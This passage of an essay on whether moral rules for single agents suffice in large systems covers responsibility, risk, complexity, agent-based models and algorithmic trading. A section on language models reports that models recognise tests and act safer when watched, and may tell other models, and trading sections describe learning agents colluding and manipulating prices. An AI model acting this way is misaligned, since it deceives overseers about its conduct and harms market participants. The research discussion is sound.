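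Floridi discusses blame in *Faultless responsibility* (2016). Suppose Alice intends one result and Bob intends another, and the two results together cause a disaster that neither intended. If people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for the disaster. Floridi proposes starting with those affected and asking whether they are better or worse off. He compares this to watching a simple machine move between good, neutral and bad states. An observer can judge that the machine has moved into a bad state without knowing who pressed the buttons or why.

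He then assigns full responsibility by default to every agent that helped cause the result, whatever it intended, though other considerations can override this default. He draws on *strict liability*, the legal principle that someone may have to answer for damage without being at fault.

Floridi's approach would make every manager in the earlier example of twenty funds fully responsible for the 21% fall. Each would then have good reason to find out what the others planned and to press for safer limits. But it would be unfair to blame them all fully, especially the manager who was willing to hold through a 19% loss and sold last. The approach is more convincing as a way of deciding who must help to prevent or repair the harm, and Floridi wants to move the emphasis from punishing individuals to the welfare of those affected.

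### Judging the system

Chopra and Singh use the term *ethics in the small* for the study of how single agents should decide. They think it has been of little use to people who build such agents. They argue that philosophers have not agreed on a principle, that no agent could compute all the consequences of its acts, and that surveys about moral dilemmas are "little more than parlor games". They point out that a driving school teaches its pupils to keep their hands on the wheel, not how to resolve grand dilemmas.

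*Ethics in the large* assesses the whole socio-technical system and how people govern it. Chopra and Singh take the example of Jean Valjean, who steals bread in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. If stealing is wrong and letting the family starve is also wrong, he has no right choice. Chopra and Singh blame the French society of the novel for putting him in that position and do not pass judgment on him.

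Their account separates the *values* that people want a system to promote, the *norms* that set what each participant must or may do, and the *outcomes*. In their example of driverless cars, privacy is one of the values. Under a norm meant to protect it, the manufacturer may record how a car operates but may not share the records without the owner's consent. Suppose the manufacturer also listens to passengers' conversations and uses them to target advertisements. No norm forbids this, but the outcome conflicts with privacy.

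Governance is the continuing effort to bring norms and outcomes into line with values. Chopra and Singh divide it into three activities:

- *Design* asks whether the norms meet everyone's requirements, and whether the designers have consulted everyone with a stake.
- *Enactment* asks whether the participants behaved as expected, for example whether owners had their cars inspected on time.
- *Adaptation* uses what happened to revise the norms. If one model of car copes with a danger that nobody foresaw, its method can become part of the safety standard.

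Chopra and Singh's main example is a mortgage lender, adapted from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The lender uses an algorithm that does not consider race, but it increasingly approves white applicants and rejects black ones, including some who deserve loans. HUD, the American housing regulator, demands an explanation from the lender. In their version, HUD finds that the lender broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent, so it clears the lender of wrongdoing.

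For example, suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for loans, and all of them would repay. A lending algorithm rejects everyone from certain districts, where 40 of the black applicants and 10 of the white applicants live. It rejects four times as many black applicants as white ones, even though it doesn't use race and treats any two applicants from the same district alike.

Chopra and Singh distinguish accountability from blame, so the lender still has to explain the result even though it did nothing blameworthy. This position is milder than Floridi's and easier to defend, since a duty to explain does not imply guilt. HUD may then change the norms to close the loophole, or require lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. Each lender would have to obey the reporting norm separately, but could do so only by looking at all its decisions together.

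### Taking risks for one user or for thousands

The lender's decisions formed an unfair pattern, but the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) shows in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that large numbers of decisions can matter even when nothing is unfair and no decision affects another. Her *moral proxy problem* is the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. It might act for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person whose job it has taken over, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls how thousands of copies behave.

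In her main case, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a *risk-neutral* agent, which considers only the average, will choose it. Thoma thinks that many people would choose to save one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. If the machine stands in for such people, it should be able to choose as they would.

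A designer has to make many such choices at once. Over a hundred independent rescues, the cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts its chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The cautious policy therefore looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

The mathematics is the same for any benefit. Suppose an agent can either provide a sure benefit of 1 or take a gamble with equal chances of providing 3 or nothing. The gamble's average benefit is 1.5, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average, is also 1.5. Over *n* independent gambles, the average total is 1.5*n* but the standard deviation of the total is only 1.5√*n*, so the average grows much faster than the spread.

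| Uses | Sure total | Average total from gambling | Standard deviation | Chance that gambling does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10, independent | 10 | 15 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 100, independent | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 1,000, independent | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | almost zero |
| 1,000, one shared toss | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |

With 1,000 independent uses, the sure total is more than ten standard deviations below the average total from gambling. But if a single coin toss decides all 1,000 uses, the total is either 3,000 or nothing. The maker then faces the same odds as a single user, with a thousand times as much at stake, and can reasonably prefer the sure benefit.

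Even a weak connection between the uses makes a large difference. If each pair of uses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

1.5√(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

With 1,000 uses and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total benefit is about 476, ten times its value when the uses are independent. The sure total of 1,000 is then only about one standard deviation below the average. Adding more uses does not remove this risk, because the standard deviation of the average benefit per use never falls below about 0.47. The results of copies of one program could easily be correlated, since the copies may share a mistake or meet the same market shock. Thoma states independence as an assumption, so her argument for risk neutrality applies only where the risks are sufficiently independent.

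Even when the uses are independent, the users may have a complaint. Over 1,000 uses, about 500 people get nothing when each could have had 1 for certain. If the benefit is money, the users could remove the conflict by agreeing to pool it and receive about 1.5 each, but they could not pool lives.

Thoma contrasts this with coordination problems, in which a common rule can suit everyone. Each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting and still prefer a world in which all cars have an altruistic one. But a risk-neutral setting leaves every user with the same odds as before and commits them to the gamble, so a cautious user has no reason to accept it.

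She finds drawbacks whether users or designers set the level of risk. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement and gives the choice to people who often have to live with the consequences of what their machines do. But if many users are cautious, more people will almost certainly die overall. Letting designers decide avoids those deaths but gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Saying that both groups share responsibility does not help with the design, because the program still has to do one thing or the other.

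### What condemns an unjust system?

Chopra and Singh say that a system's norms are its ethics "for all practical purposes". If norms were the whole of ethics, nobody could criticise a slave society in which everyone obeyed the norms. Their definition of an ethical system avoids this result because it lets an abolitionist condemn the slave society by her own values. But it equally lets a slave owner condemn a free society by his values, and it gives no reason to side with the abolitionist.

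Better governance does not necessarily help, because if only the slave owners took part, they could bring the norms and outcomes perfectly into line with their own values. Chopra and Singh ask whether the designers consulted everyone with a stake. Asking this would reveal the problem, since the slaves had no say. But the question relies on the principle that people should have a say in the rules they live under, which is contrary to the slave society's own norms.

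Floridi acknowledges this difficulty. He uses the term *infraethics* for things such as trust and openness that help people to act well but are not necessarily good in themselves. A society of Nazi fanatics could have a great deal of both. He compares infraethics to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. He says that studying infraethics presupposes an understanding of good and evil.

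Hayek has more trouble explaining why slavery is wrong. He thinks nobody can ever know a universally valid system of ethics, and that rules succeed because the groups that follow them survive and grow. But a society can grow while keeping slaves. Hayek can reply that it would grow faster with free markets, but then the wrongness of slavery would depend on an economic comparison.

The more obvious objection is that slavery harms the slaves and treats them unfairly. The ideas of harm and unfairness apply to one owner and one slave just as they do to an empire. People who want rules for large systems therefore still need familiar morality to judge which systems are bad.

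### A failed rule or a failed application?

A defender of small-scale rules can go further and argue that if we can condemn bad systems using the familiar ideas of harm and fairness, perhaps the rules never failed and people merely applied them badly.

In some cases, a large system changes how people follow a moral rule but not the rule itself. *The Ethics of Technology* (Mitcham, 2020) describes how people used to judge whether water was safe by looking at it, smelling it and tasting a little. In industrial cities, chemicals that nobody can see, smell or taste often contaminate the water, and residents have no other source. Governments therefore need technical agencies to provide and monitor the water. The rule against giving people unsafe water has not changed, but following it now also involves laboratories and taxes.

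The mortgage case is harder. The lender followed the rule against using race as a criterion, but deserving applicants were still denied loans, so that rule was not enough. The principle behind it, that equally reliable borrowers deserve equal treatment, seems to explain what went wrong. In the invented numbers, however, the algorithm also rejected ten reliable white applicants for living in the same districts. If it is wrong to reject reliable borrowers because of where they live, those ten were wronged too. If the black applicants suffered a further wrong, it lay in the unequal pattern of rejections. That pattern can't be found by checking applications one at a time, and a rule that applies to each application separately can't forbid it.

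Climate change also requires more than better application of moral rules made for single agents. A driver can use Parfit's reasoning to see that she may be contributing to a serious wrong, but not to work out how much she may emit. That depends on a limit on everyone's total emissions and a fair way of dividing it. Fairness is an old idea, but the limit and the shares have to be set for the system as a whole.

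Thoma's rescue centre is the clearest case in which applying the rules better would not be enough. Everyone involved can understand the rules, know the exact odds and agree that each life matters equally, yet a cautious user and a designer can still reasonably want the machine to choose differently. Somebody has to decide whose attitude to risk the machine will follow, and a rule for a single rescue does not settle that.

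Rules for whole systems require information that single agents often lack. A designer who decides that thousands of machines should gamble needs to know whether their risks are independent, and may not discover that the risks are linked until all the machines fail together. HUD can use quarterly reports to find a gap between black and white applicants if lenders record race, but it cannot use them to find discrimination against a group that nobody has thought to count.

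## Can a large system be understood well enough to test a rule in it?

A regulator can set sensible rules for a whole market only if she knows how the market behaves, and some thinkers doubt that anyone can know enough. Their reasons include missing data and accidents that develop too fast to follow. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by simulating towns and markets on a computer, where they can see everything and change one rule at a time.

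### Patterns and single events

Hayek (1964) argued in *The theory of complex phenomena* that people who study economies and other complex phenomena should predict patterns, because they cannot predict particular events. An economist may know that prices swing more widely when traders borrow heavily, without knowing what any share will cost next Friday.

The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that observation can easily refute. On a common reading of him, "this planet's orbit is a circle" is a better starting hypothesis than "this planet's orbit is an ellipse", because it takes fewer measurements to disprove. Hayek resisted this reading. He replied that a theory of something complex needs many interacting variables, which make it harder to refute, and he thought researchers should accept this in return for a better understanding.

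In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall finds two obstacles to full explanation in Hayek's work. The *data problem* is that nobody can collect all the facts a model would need. The *theory problem* is that a model may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. In the earlier example of twenty funds, an observer who did not know the funds' limits would have a data problem. An observer whose model left out coupling would have a theory problem, and would predict a fall of 1% however good the data were.

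Measurement can also mislead. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that economists can get figures on only some aspects of complex events. His example was the theory that employment depends on total spending. He thought it was probably the only explanation of mass unemployment with strong quantitative support, but still false. A test of the spoofing ban could go wrong in the same way. An exchange has records of orders and cancellations but not of what traders intended. If quick cancellations became rarer, researchers might conclude that the ban had reduced spoofing when spoofers had only learned to cancel more slowly.

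More precise measurement sometimes helps only a little. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that in some systems two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. If an error in measuring such a system doubles every day, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten days.

Predictions of patterns can still be precise. According to an introduction to a reprint of Hayek's essay, researchers can predict where a system will change from orderly to chaotic behaviour, and can test that prediction strictly enough to satisfy Popper. The twenty funds have such a boundary. The prediction is that a 1% shock starts a cascade only if the coupling is at least 1. It does not cover when bad news will come, but a cascade from such a shock at a coupling of 0.6 would refute it.

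Whether a pattern is enough to test a moral rule depends on the standard. "Prices should rarely fall by more than 10% in a day" is a standard about a pattern, but "No patient's diagnosis should ever reach an employer" is not, because a single event violates it.

### Accidents that develop too fast

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that describes systems by two properties (*Normal Accidents*, 1984). In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence of operations. In a system with *tight coupling*, there is no slack between the parts, so a change in one immediately affects the next. Perrow's use of "coupling" also covers how much time anyone has to step in, while the term as used for the funds refers only to strength.

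When a system has both properties, small failures can combine faster than its operators can make sense of them. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. The essay *when accidents are normal* contrasts the usual search for whoever made the last mistake with Perrow's question of how ordinary operations could combine into a catastrophe.

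Large systems are hard to understand partly because their components can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers who checked every pair would still have checked almost none of the larger combinations. Safeguards add more components, and Perrow argues that they can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the disaster.

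Perrow's argument is about whether people can understand a system in time to act, not whether they can understand it at all. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on an American government site about patient safety, describes complexity as a condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. Investigators with months to spare may be able to work it out. This difference affects which moral rules people can follow. A trader with half a second to decide cannot follow the rule "do not sell if this will start a crash", but he can follow a rule that requires him to choose a limit in advance, and researchers can take their time studying that rule.

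Perrow also thought that some systems can become easier to understand. In air traffic control, better organisation and equipment reduced the complexity and loosened the coupling. A regulator who cannot test a rule in a market might therefore change the market first, for instance by requiring trading to pause after a sharp fall.

Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, writes that Perrow named financial markets as a new field for his theory in a 1999 afterword. Collins adds that Perrow's treatment of the millennium computer bug looks slightly overblown in hindsight. It is hard to find evidence against a claim that an accident is inevitable when the claim gives no date. If each plant of a certain type has a 0.1% chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in thirty years is about 3% for a single plant and 95% for a hundred independent plants. A long safe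 record at one plant is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but regulators can pool the records of many plants. They cannot pool records in this way for the world's financial system, because there is only one.

### Effects that nobody will trace

Hayek and Perrow worried mainly about outcomes that people would eventually see. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) concerns outcomes that nobody will ever trace to their cause. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's story of Richard, a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The point also applies to everyday acts. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change who conceives which child, and everything that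 child does then becomes a consequence of the act.

Greaves explains that these effects probably do not all cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value. Their total will typically be about 80 units from zero. If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units, it has only about a 54% chance of turning out better overall.

Greaves replies that the act is still the better choice. We have no reason to think that helping the old lady is more likely to lead to a future dictator than leaving her on the kerb. If both acts are equally likely to do so, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected value, which stays at 10. She calls this *simple* cluelessness and considers it harmless.

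Greaves's reply relies on a version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if they are "red", "blue", "green" and so on. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, since doctors and statisticians rely on similar reasoning. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

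Shiller doubts that the effects last. If chance events are common, they may act like a fair shuffle, which makes it irrelevant which card someone put on top of the deck beforehand.

In *complex* cluelessness, there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save children's lives. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes things better and that it makes them worse. The principle of indifference doesn't help here because the arguments are not symmetric.

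A rule for a whole society is more likely to raise this second problem. Suppose strict confidentiality leads patients to see their doctors earlier, which is worth 8 units, but slows medical research. One careful estimate of the eventual loss is 3 units and another is 12, so the rule is worth either 5 or −4. Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should keep both estimates rather than force themselves to settle on one. A liberal criterion would then permit either adopting or rejecting the rule. A restrictive criterion would permit neither, so it would not help a legislator, who has to do one or the other.

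The two kinds of cluelessness also affect a test differently. Accidental effects are like noise, and they largely average out in the recorded outcomes if a study includes enough hospitals. The slowing of research would shift every hospital's results in the same direction, perhaps twenty years after the study ended, so adding more hospitals would not reveal it. More encouragingly, Joanna Burch-Brown argues in a reply to Lenman, which Shiller mentions, that people can know the typical consequences of a type of act even if they cannot know those of a single act, and rules apply to types of act.

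Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks there is no true answer to whether a coin that was never tossed would have landed heads, and therefore no fact about how history would have gone after an act that nobody performed. By the same argument, there may be no fact about whether the market would have crashed last May without the spoofing ban. He considers several ways around this problem, such as judging acts by probabilities or by short-term consequences that are not too specific. Statistical tests of rules already work much like this, because they compare how often crashes happen within a year under each rule and do not try to describe what would have happened in a particular year.

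### Studying one part at a time

Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, gave a reason for more confidence. He observed that many complex systems consist of parts within parts, with strong links inside each part and weak links between parts. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes his two main findings, that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

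*The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of Simon's paper for people who work in organisations, mentions his example of heat moving between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. Suppose one room has cubicles at 30° and 20°, and the next has cubicles at 10° and 0°. Differences within a room halve every minute, but the difference between the rooms halves every hundred minutes. After five minutes, both cubicles in the first room are at about 25° and both in the second are at about 5°. After a day, the whole building is at 15°. You could predict the first five minutes in one room without measuring the other. To predict the rest of the day, you would need the other room's average temperature but not each cubicle's.

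If hospitals are like these rooms, researchers can test a confidentiality rule in one hospital for a month and largely ignore the other hospitals. In a ten-year test they would have to account for the others, but perhaps only through a few averages, such as how often hospitals share records.

This approach fails if weak links can have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) makes this objection, noting that non-linear interactions make it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. In the market of twenty funds, with the coupling set at 1, no fund sells if bad news lowers the price by 0.99%. But if a neighbouring market pushes the price down by another 0.01 percentage points, the first fund reaches its limit, all twenty sell, and the price falls by 21%. A researcher who left out the tiny link between the two markets would miss almost the whole fall.

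Speed is another difficulty, because the short run, the period before outside influences arrive, may last less than a second when programs trade with one another. Parts can also fail together without interacting. Two hospitals in different countries that have no contact will both expose their patients' identities if they use the same faulty program to remove names from records. Simon conceded that important systems without this layered structure might be largely beyond our understanding, because tracing all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation.

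### Mixing people and machines

Tsvetkova and colleagues doubt that anyone can deduce the behaviour of a system of people and machines from the people or the machines alone. In one experiment they review, researchers trained bots on human behaviour and had them play a game about forming groups. Mixed groups of people and bots did worse than groups of only people or only bots, rather than falling somewhere in between.

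Small details can reverse an effect. In one study, bots that acted slightly at random helped people coordinate when they held central positions in a network. A few bots that always cooperated, and whose identity was hidden, could make people more cooperative, but mostly if they were widely spread. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups. In markets, the benefits of machines depend on how many there are, how fast they decide and how good their information is.

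This scepticism is weaker than it first appears. Researchers put people and bots together and observed them, which is how Tsvetkova and colleagues know that mixed groups can surprise us. Their evidence counts against deducing the result in advance, and they recommend studying such systems with the methods of complexity science, which include simulation.

### Eight people in a row

An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which many programmed agents follow stated rules and the researcher observes the collective result. Building one takes four steps:

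1. Decide who the agents are and what each can observe.
2. Give each agent a rule for acting on what it observes.
3. Let the agents act in turn, so that each act changes what the others face.
4. Record the collective result, then repeat with other starting positions or with one rule changed.

The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known early agent-based model around 1970, to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. He placed two kinds of agents on a board, and an agent moved if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The two kinds became strongly separated even when every agent would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood. In common computer versions, agents that want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them often end up with about 70%.

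A row of eight people is enough to show how this happens. Four are type O and four are type X, and each is content if at least half of their next-door neighbours are their own type. A person at either end has only one neighbour, so they are content only if that neighbour is their own type. Starting from the left, each discontented person moves to the nearest place where they would be content.

| Move | Row afterwards |
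|---|---|
| Start | O X O X O X O X |
| First person moves one place right | X O O X O X O X |
| Person now at the left end moves two places right | O O X X O X O X |
| Fifth person moves one place right | O O X X X O O X |
| Last person moves two places left | O O X X X X O O |

Everyone is now content, so nobody moves again. The average share of neighbours of one's own type has risen from zero to 75%, although nobody asked for more than half.

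The order of moves matters too. If the sixth person in the third row of the table had moved before the fifth, and had gone one place right, the row would have ended as O O X X O O X X. Everyone would have been just as content, with an average share of 62.5%. Knowing all eight people's preferences is therefore not enough to predict the final row.

### Varying a moral rule in a model

Suppose the moral rule is "do not insist on being in the majority where you live", and all eight people obey it. To test whether the rule composes, the researcher has to choose a standard before running the model. If she sets a maximum of 65% for the average share of like neighbours, the first outcome fails and the second passes, so the rule does not compose in this model.

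She can then vary the rule. If she forbids people to move, the row stays perfectly mixed and passes the test, but four people at a time cannot be expected to give up choosing where they live just to meet a numerical standard. A better standard would also count how many people are content. She could also vary compliance, having 5%, 50% and then 100% of the agents follow a rule, to see whether a small trial would predict the effect of full compliance.

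A computer also lets researchers repeat an experiment many times, which they cannot do with the real financial system. A researcher can run a hundred artificial markets for thirty simulated years each. If none crashes in those 3,000 years, an annual crash risk above 0.1% is unlikely in the conditions she simulated. The market could still crash in conditions she left out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a related proof that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify how an AI system will behave over an unlimited range of inputs.

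### The same pattern from different causes

A model that reproduces a real-world pattern may still have the wrong cause. If the families in a town live in the order O O X X X X O O, mild preferences about neighbours could have produced that pattern. But the four middle houses might instead be expensive because they are near the station, and the X families might be richer, with nobody caring who lives next door. Or landlords might be turning O families away from the middle of the street.

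If a researcher thinks three explanations are equally likely, and a model of each produces the same pattern in 90% of its runs, then finding that pattern leaves them equally likely. It rules out models that cannot produce the pattern, but it does not help the researcher choose among these three.

The choice between these causes matters because a moral rule has to address the right one. Asking people to be more tolerant of their neighbours might work if their preferences are responsible. It would not change house prices, and if landlords are to blame, it would be addressed to the wrong people.

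Researchers can look for evidence on which the models' predictions differ. If preferences are the cause, families should tend to leave after neighbours of the other type arrive. If money is the cause, they should tend to leave after rents rise. Unlike a map of the finished town, records of who moved and when could separate these explanations. Testing one part of the model directly, for example by sending landlords matched applications from O and X families, would help more than running the model another thousand times.

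Hayek similarly thought that we would learn little from statistics on a population of computers unless we also had the code running on them. Trading programs look like ideal subjects for this kind of research because, unlike people, they have readable code.

### Can a trading program tell where it is?

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, makes a strong case for studying such programs in simulated markets. He thinks the alternatives are poor because economists have no established theory of equilibrium for large learning algorithms that trade with one another, and no data on which real traders use which algorithms. So he and his colleagues Winston Dou and Yan Ji simulate a market with traders who buy and sell at random, a market maker who sets prices, and long-term investors who ignore news. Learning algorithms act as the speculators, who receive information about an asset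 and decide how to trade on it.

Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated profits for every possible action in every situation. After each trade, it adjusts the estimate towards the latest result. If the estimate is 10, the latest result is 20 and the algorithm gives new results a weight of one-tenth, the new estimate is 11. The algorithm sometimes tries other actions to see whether they earn more. In these simulations, the algorithms learned to collude and manipulate prices.

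Goldstein argues that these experiments largely avoid two weaknesses of experiments on people. Recruiting people is expensive, whereas algorithms can trade repeatedly at little cost. People may also behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, while algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". He concludes that the results are quite credible evidence about real markets.

He is partly right about algorithms of this kind. A table of situations built from prices and trades has no entry for "this is an experiment", so the algorithm cannot behave differently because it is being studied. But external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the study, also requires the study to resemble the world. A thermostat cannot detect that it is in a laboratory either, yet tests in a small, sealed laboratory could still give a poor idea of how well it would heat a draughty house.

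Goldstein found that the algorithms' behavior depended on the market and on their design. They colluded when random trading was low and when it was high, but not in between, and manipulation appeared with algorithms that could plan ahead. To apply these results to a particular exchange, someone would need to know how much random trading it has and what sort of algorithms its traders use, but Goldstein says the available data do not show which algorithms are in use. Real markets also contain people, and he expects them to remain because they have information the algorithms lack. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that people trade differently when machines are present.

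Running a model more times does not correct its differences from the real market. With a hundred times as many runs, a researcher can estimate the model's average result ten times more precisely, but if that average is 8 and the real market would give 5, her estimate only gets closer to 8. She would do better to use the same computing time to simulate different markets and mixtures of algorithms, and see how widely the result holds.

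The experiments are still valuable because they show that collusion can arise without any message between traders or any intention to collude. However, they do not measure how often this happens on real exchanges.

### Language models that recognise a test

Goldstein's argument about the laboratory is weaker for language models. A language model receives information about its situation as text, and its training text includes descriptions of how researchers test language models. In 2025, developers and independent researchers reported that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some models' written reasoning included remarks about this.

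A model's recognition that it is being tested can affect the results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often in standard safety tests. This suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is, though the experiment does not measure how large the effect is in models without that training. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being monitored.

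An example with invented figures shows how this could distort a test of a moral rule. Suppose a model follows the rule 99% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 90% of the time otherwise. It recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Researchers will find that it breaks the rule in about 4.6% of test cases, but in real use it will break the rule about twice as often, in 9.6% of cases. In a system close to a threshold, like the funds, an error of that size could cause researchers to miss a cascade.

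A test could also overstate misconduct, because a model that takes a simulated market for a game might lie to its rivals more freely than it would if real customers were involved. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the true figure is worse than the one they measured. In a group of models, one that recognises the test can also tell the others.

Realistic tests reduce the problem, and so does studying records of what models did in real use. Researchers can also vary how artificial a test looks. If a model behaves differently when only the test's appearance changes, its laboratory results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

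### What a test could deliver

A regulator might try to stop spoofing by requiring every trading program to leave its orders open for at least one second. What she could learn from testing this rule depends on which of these thinkers is right.

Hayek would accept that someone testing a rule in a market can predict a pattern, for instance that large orders will disappear less often just before a price moves. If they disappeared as often as before, that would count against the rule. He would not expect the tester to predict any particular price, and he would warn that the orders she can count may not be the ones that matter.

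Perrow would advise her to look at what happens when something goes wrong. Under the rule, a program that malfunctions and floods the market with orders could not withdraw them for a second, so the rule might remove some of the slack that keeps errors small. She could rehearse such failures on a copy of the exchange's systems, but even a rehearsal that found no problems would cover only the combinations of failures that somebody had thought of.

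If Simon's approach holds, she could try the rule on one exchange for a few weeks and learn how traders there respond. She would first have to check how quickly they can move to another exchange. If they can move within minutes, the trial will mostly show what happens when one exchange is stricter than the others.

A modeller could impose the rule on every exchange at once and run the model many times, varying the mix of algorithms and the level of random trading. If the rule led to crashes in some runs, the regulator would know which conditions to look for in the real market. If it never did, she would have a reason to run a real trial, and a stronger one if the model had already predicted something about the market that its builders didn't know when they made it.

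Even after a successful trial, the regulator would face one of Greaves's complex cases. She could report that crashes became rarer over two years and that small investors paid no more to trade. But her data would not settle whether safer trading would also draw people's savings into shares, or whether that would be good for them thirty years later, and there would be reasonable arguments both ways.

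## Do rules for single trading agents keep a market fair and stable?

Rules for traders usually assume that a person chose the strategy, and this becomes less true as programs take more initiative. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) describes four levels of initiative, using the example of a program for *arbitrage*, which means profiting from different prices for the same asset. In a simple case from *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016), a share costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, so a program makes $2 by buying in the first and selling in the second.

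At Wellman's lowest level, the program only searches for such gaps. At the next, it moves prices to widen them, for instance by spoofing. At a higher level still, it creates new openings for arbitrage by designing financial instruments or splitting a market into parts. At the top level, it subverts markets maliciously, perhaps by hacking accounts to spread false news. A firm might tell its program only to make money and leave it to find a method by trial and error. The program might then begin to manipulate prices without anyone at the firm having decided that it should.

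### Spoofing in six-tenths of a second

Wellman reproduces a British regulator's record of one round of trading by Michael Coscia, the trader in the American spoofing case described earlier. The record shows how little time spoofing takes.

| Milliseconds | Orders he wanted filled | Orders he meant to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offers to buy 17 lots at 115.86 | |
| 23–231 | | Offers to sell 261 lots at 115.87 to 115.89 |
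| 232–234 | Buys the 17 lots | |
| 257–265 | | Cancels all the offers to sell |
| 294 | Offers to sell 17 lots at 115.88 | |
| 316–550 | | Offers to buy 309 lots at 115.82 to 115.86 |
| 579 | Sells the 17 lots | |
| 593–609 | | Cancels all the offers to buy |

The false offers to sell were fifteen times the size of his real order. They made it look as if the price was about to fall, so other traders sold to him. He then placed false offers to buy and sold for more than he had paid.

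The ban depends on intent because a single cancelled order looks much the same whether or not the trader was honest. A program that found Coscia's sequence of orders by trial and error could leave the same record, but there would be no instructions to a programmer to show what the orders were for.

Wellman's team simulated spoofing and found that it can exploit traders who use other people's orders to predict prices. A program can also learn to manipulate without placing false orders, as Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman showed by simulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). A *benchmark* is a published figure, such as an average of recent prices, that other contracts use to settle payments. The researchers took an agent that held contracts tied to the benchmark and trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that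 have earned high rewards. The agent learned to trade in ways that moved the benchmark in its favour. It earned less from the trades themselves, but its gains on the contracts more than made up for this.

Suppose an agent overpays by $1 on each of 1,000 shares, which raises the benchmark by a tenth of a point. If it holds contracts that gain $100,000 for every point the benchmark rises, it loses $1,000 on the shares and makes $10,000 on the contracts. The spoofing ban does not apply because the agent intended every order to be filled. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman consider this kind of agent in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*.

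One agent is enough to do this harm, so it is not a failure of composition. A different small-scale rule could prevent it without anyone having to judge intent, by forbidding anyone with a large position in a benchmark to trade in the market that sets it. But the rule would also stop some honest firms from protecting themselves against losses.

### A market with two speculators

When several learning programs share a market, they can do harm that none of them would do alone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study this in the simulated market described earlier, usually with two speculators. Each round, traders deal in a new asset that expires when the round ends. The speculators know what it will be worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Random traders place orders that the paper calls noise. Long-term investors buy more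 when the price falls below the asset's usual value. The market maker sees the total of the speculators' and random traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets one price for the round.

A speculator in a cartel would trade less than a competing one. Suppose the asset is worth *d* more than usual and each unit ordered raises the price by λ. If *I* speculators each maximise their own profit for the round, each buys *d*/[(*I* + 1)λ], whereas in a cartel that maximised their joint profit, each would buy *d*/(2*I*λ). For two speculators, these amounts are *d*/(3λ) and *d*/(4λ).

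The next table follows from these formulas. It shows one speculator's expected profit, in units chosen so that each earns 8 when both compete.

| | The other competes | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **This speculator competes** | 8 | 10 |
| **This speculator holds back** | 7.5 | 9 |

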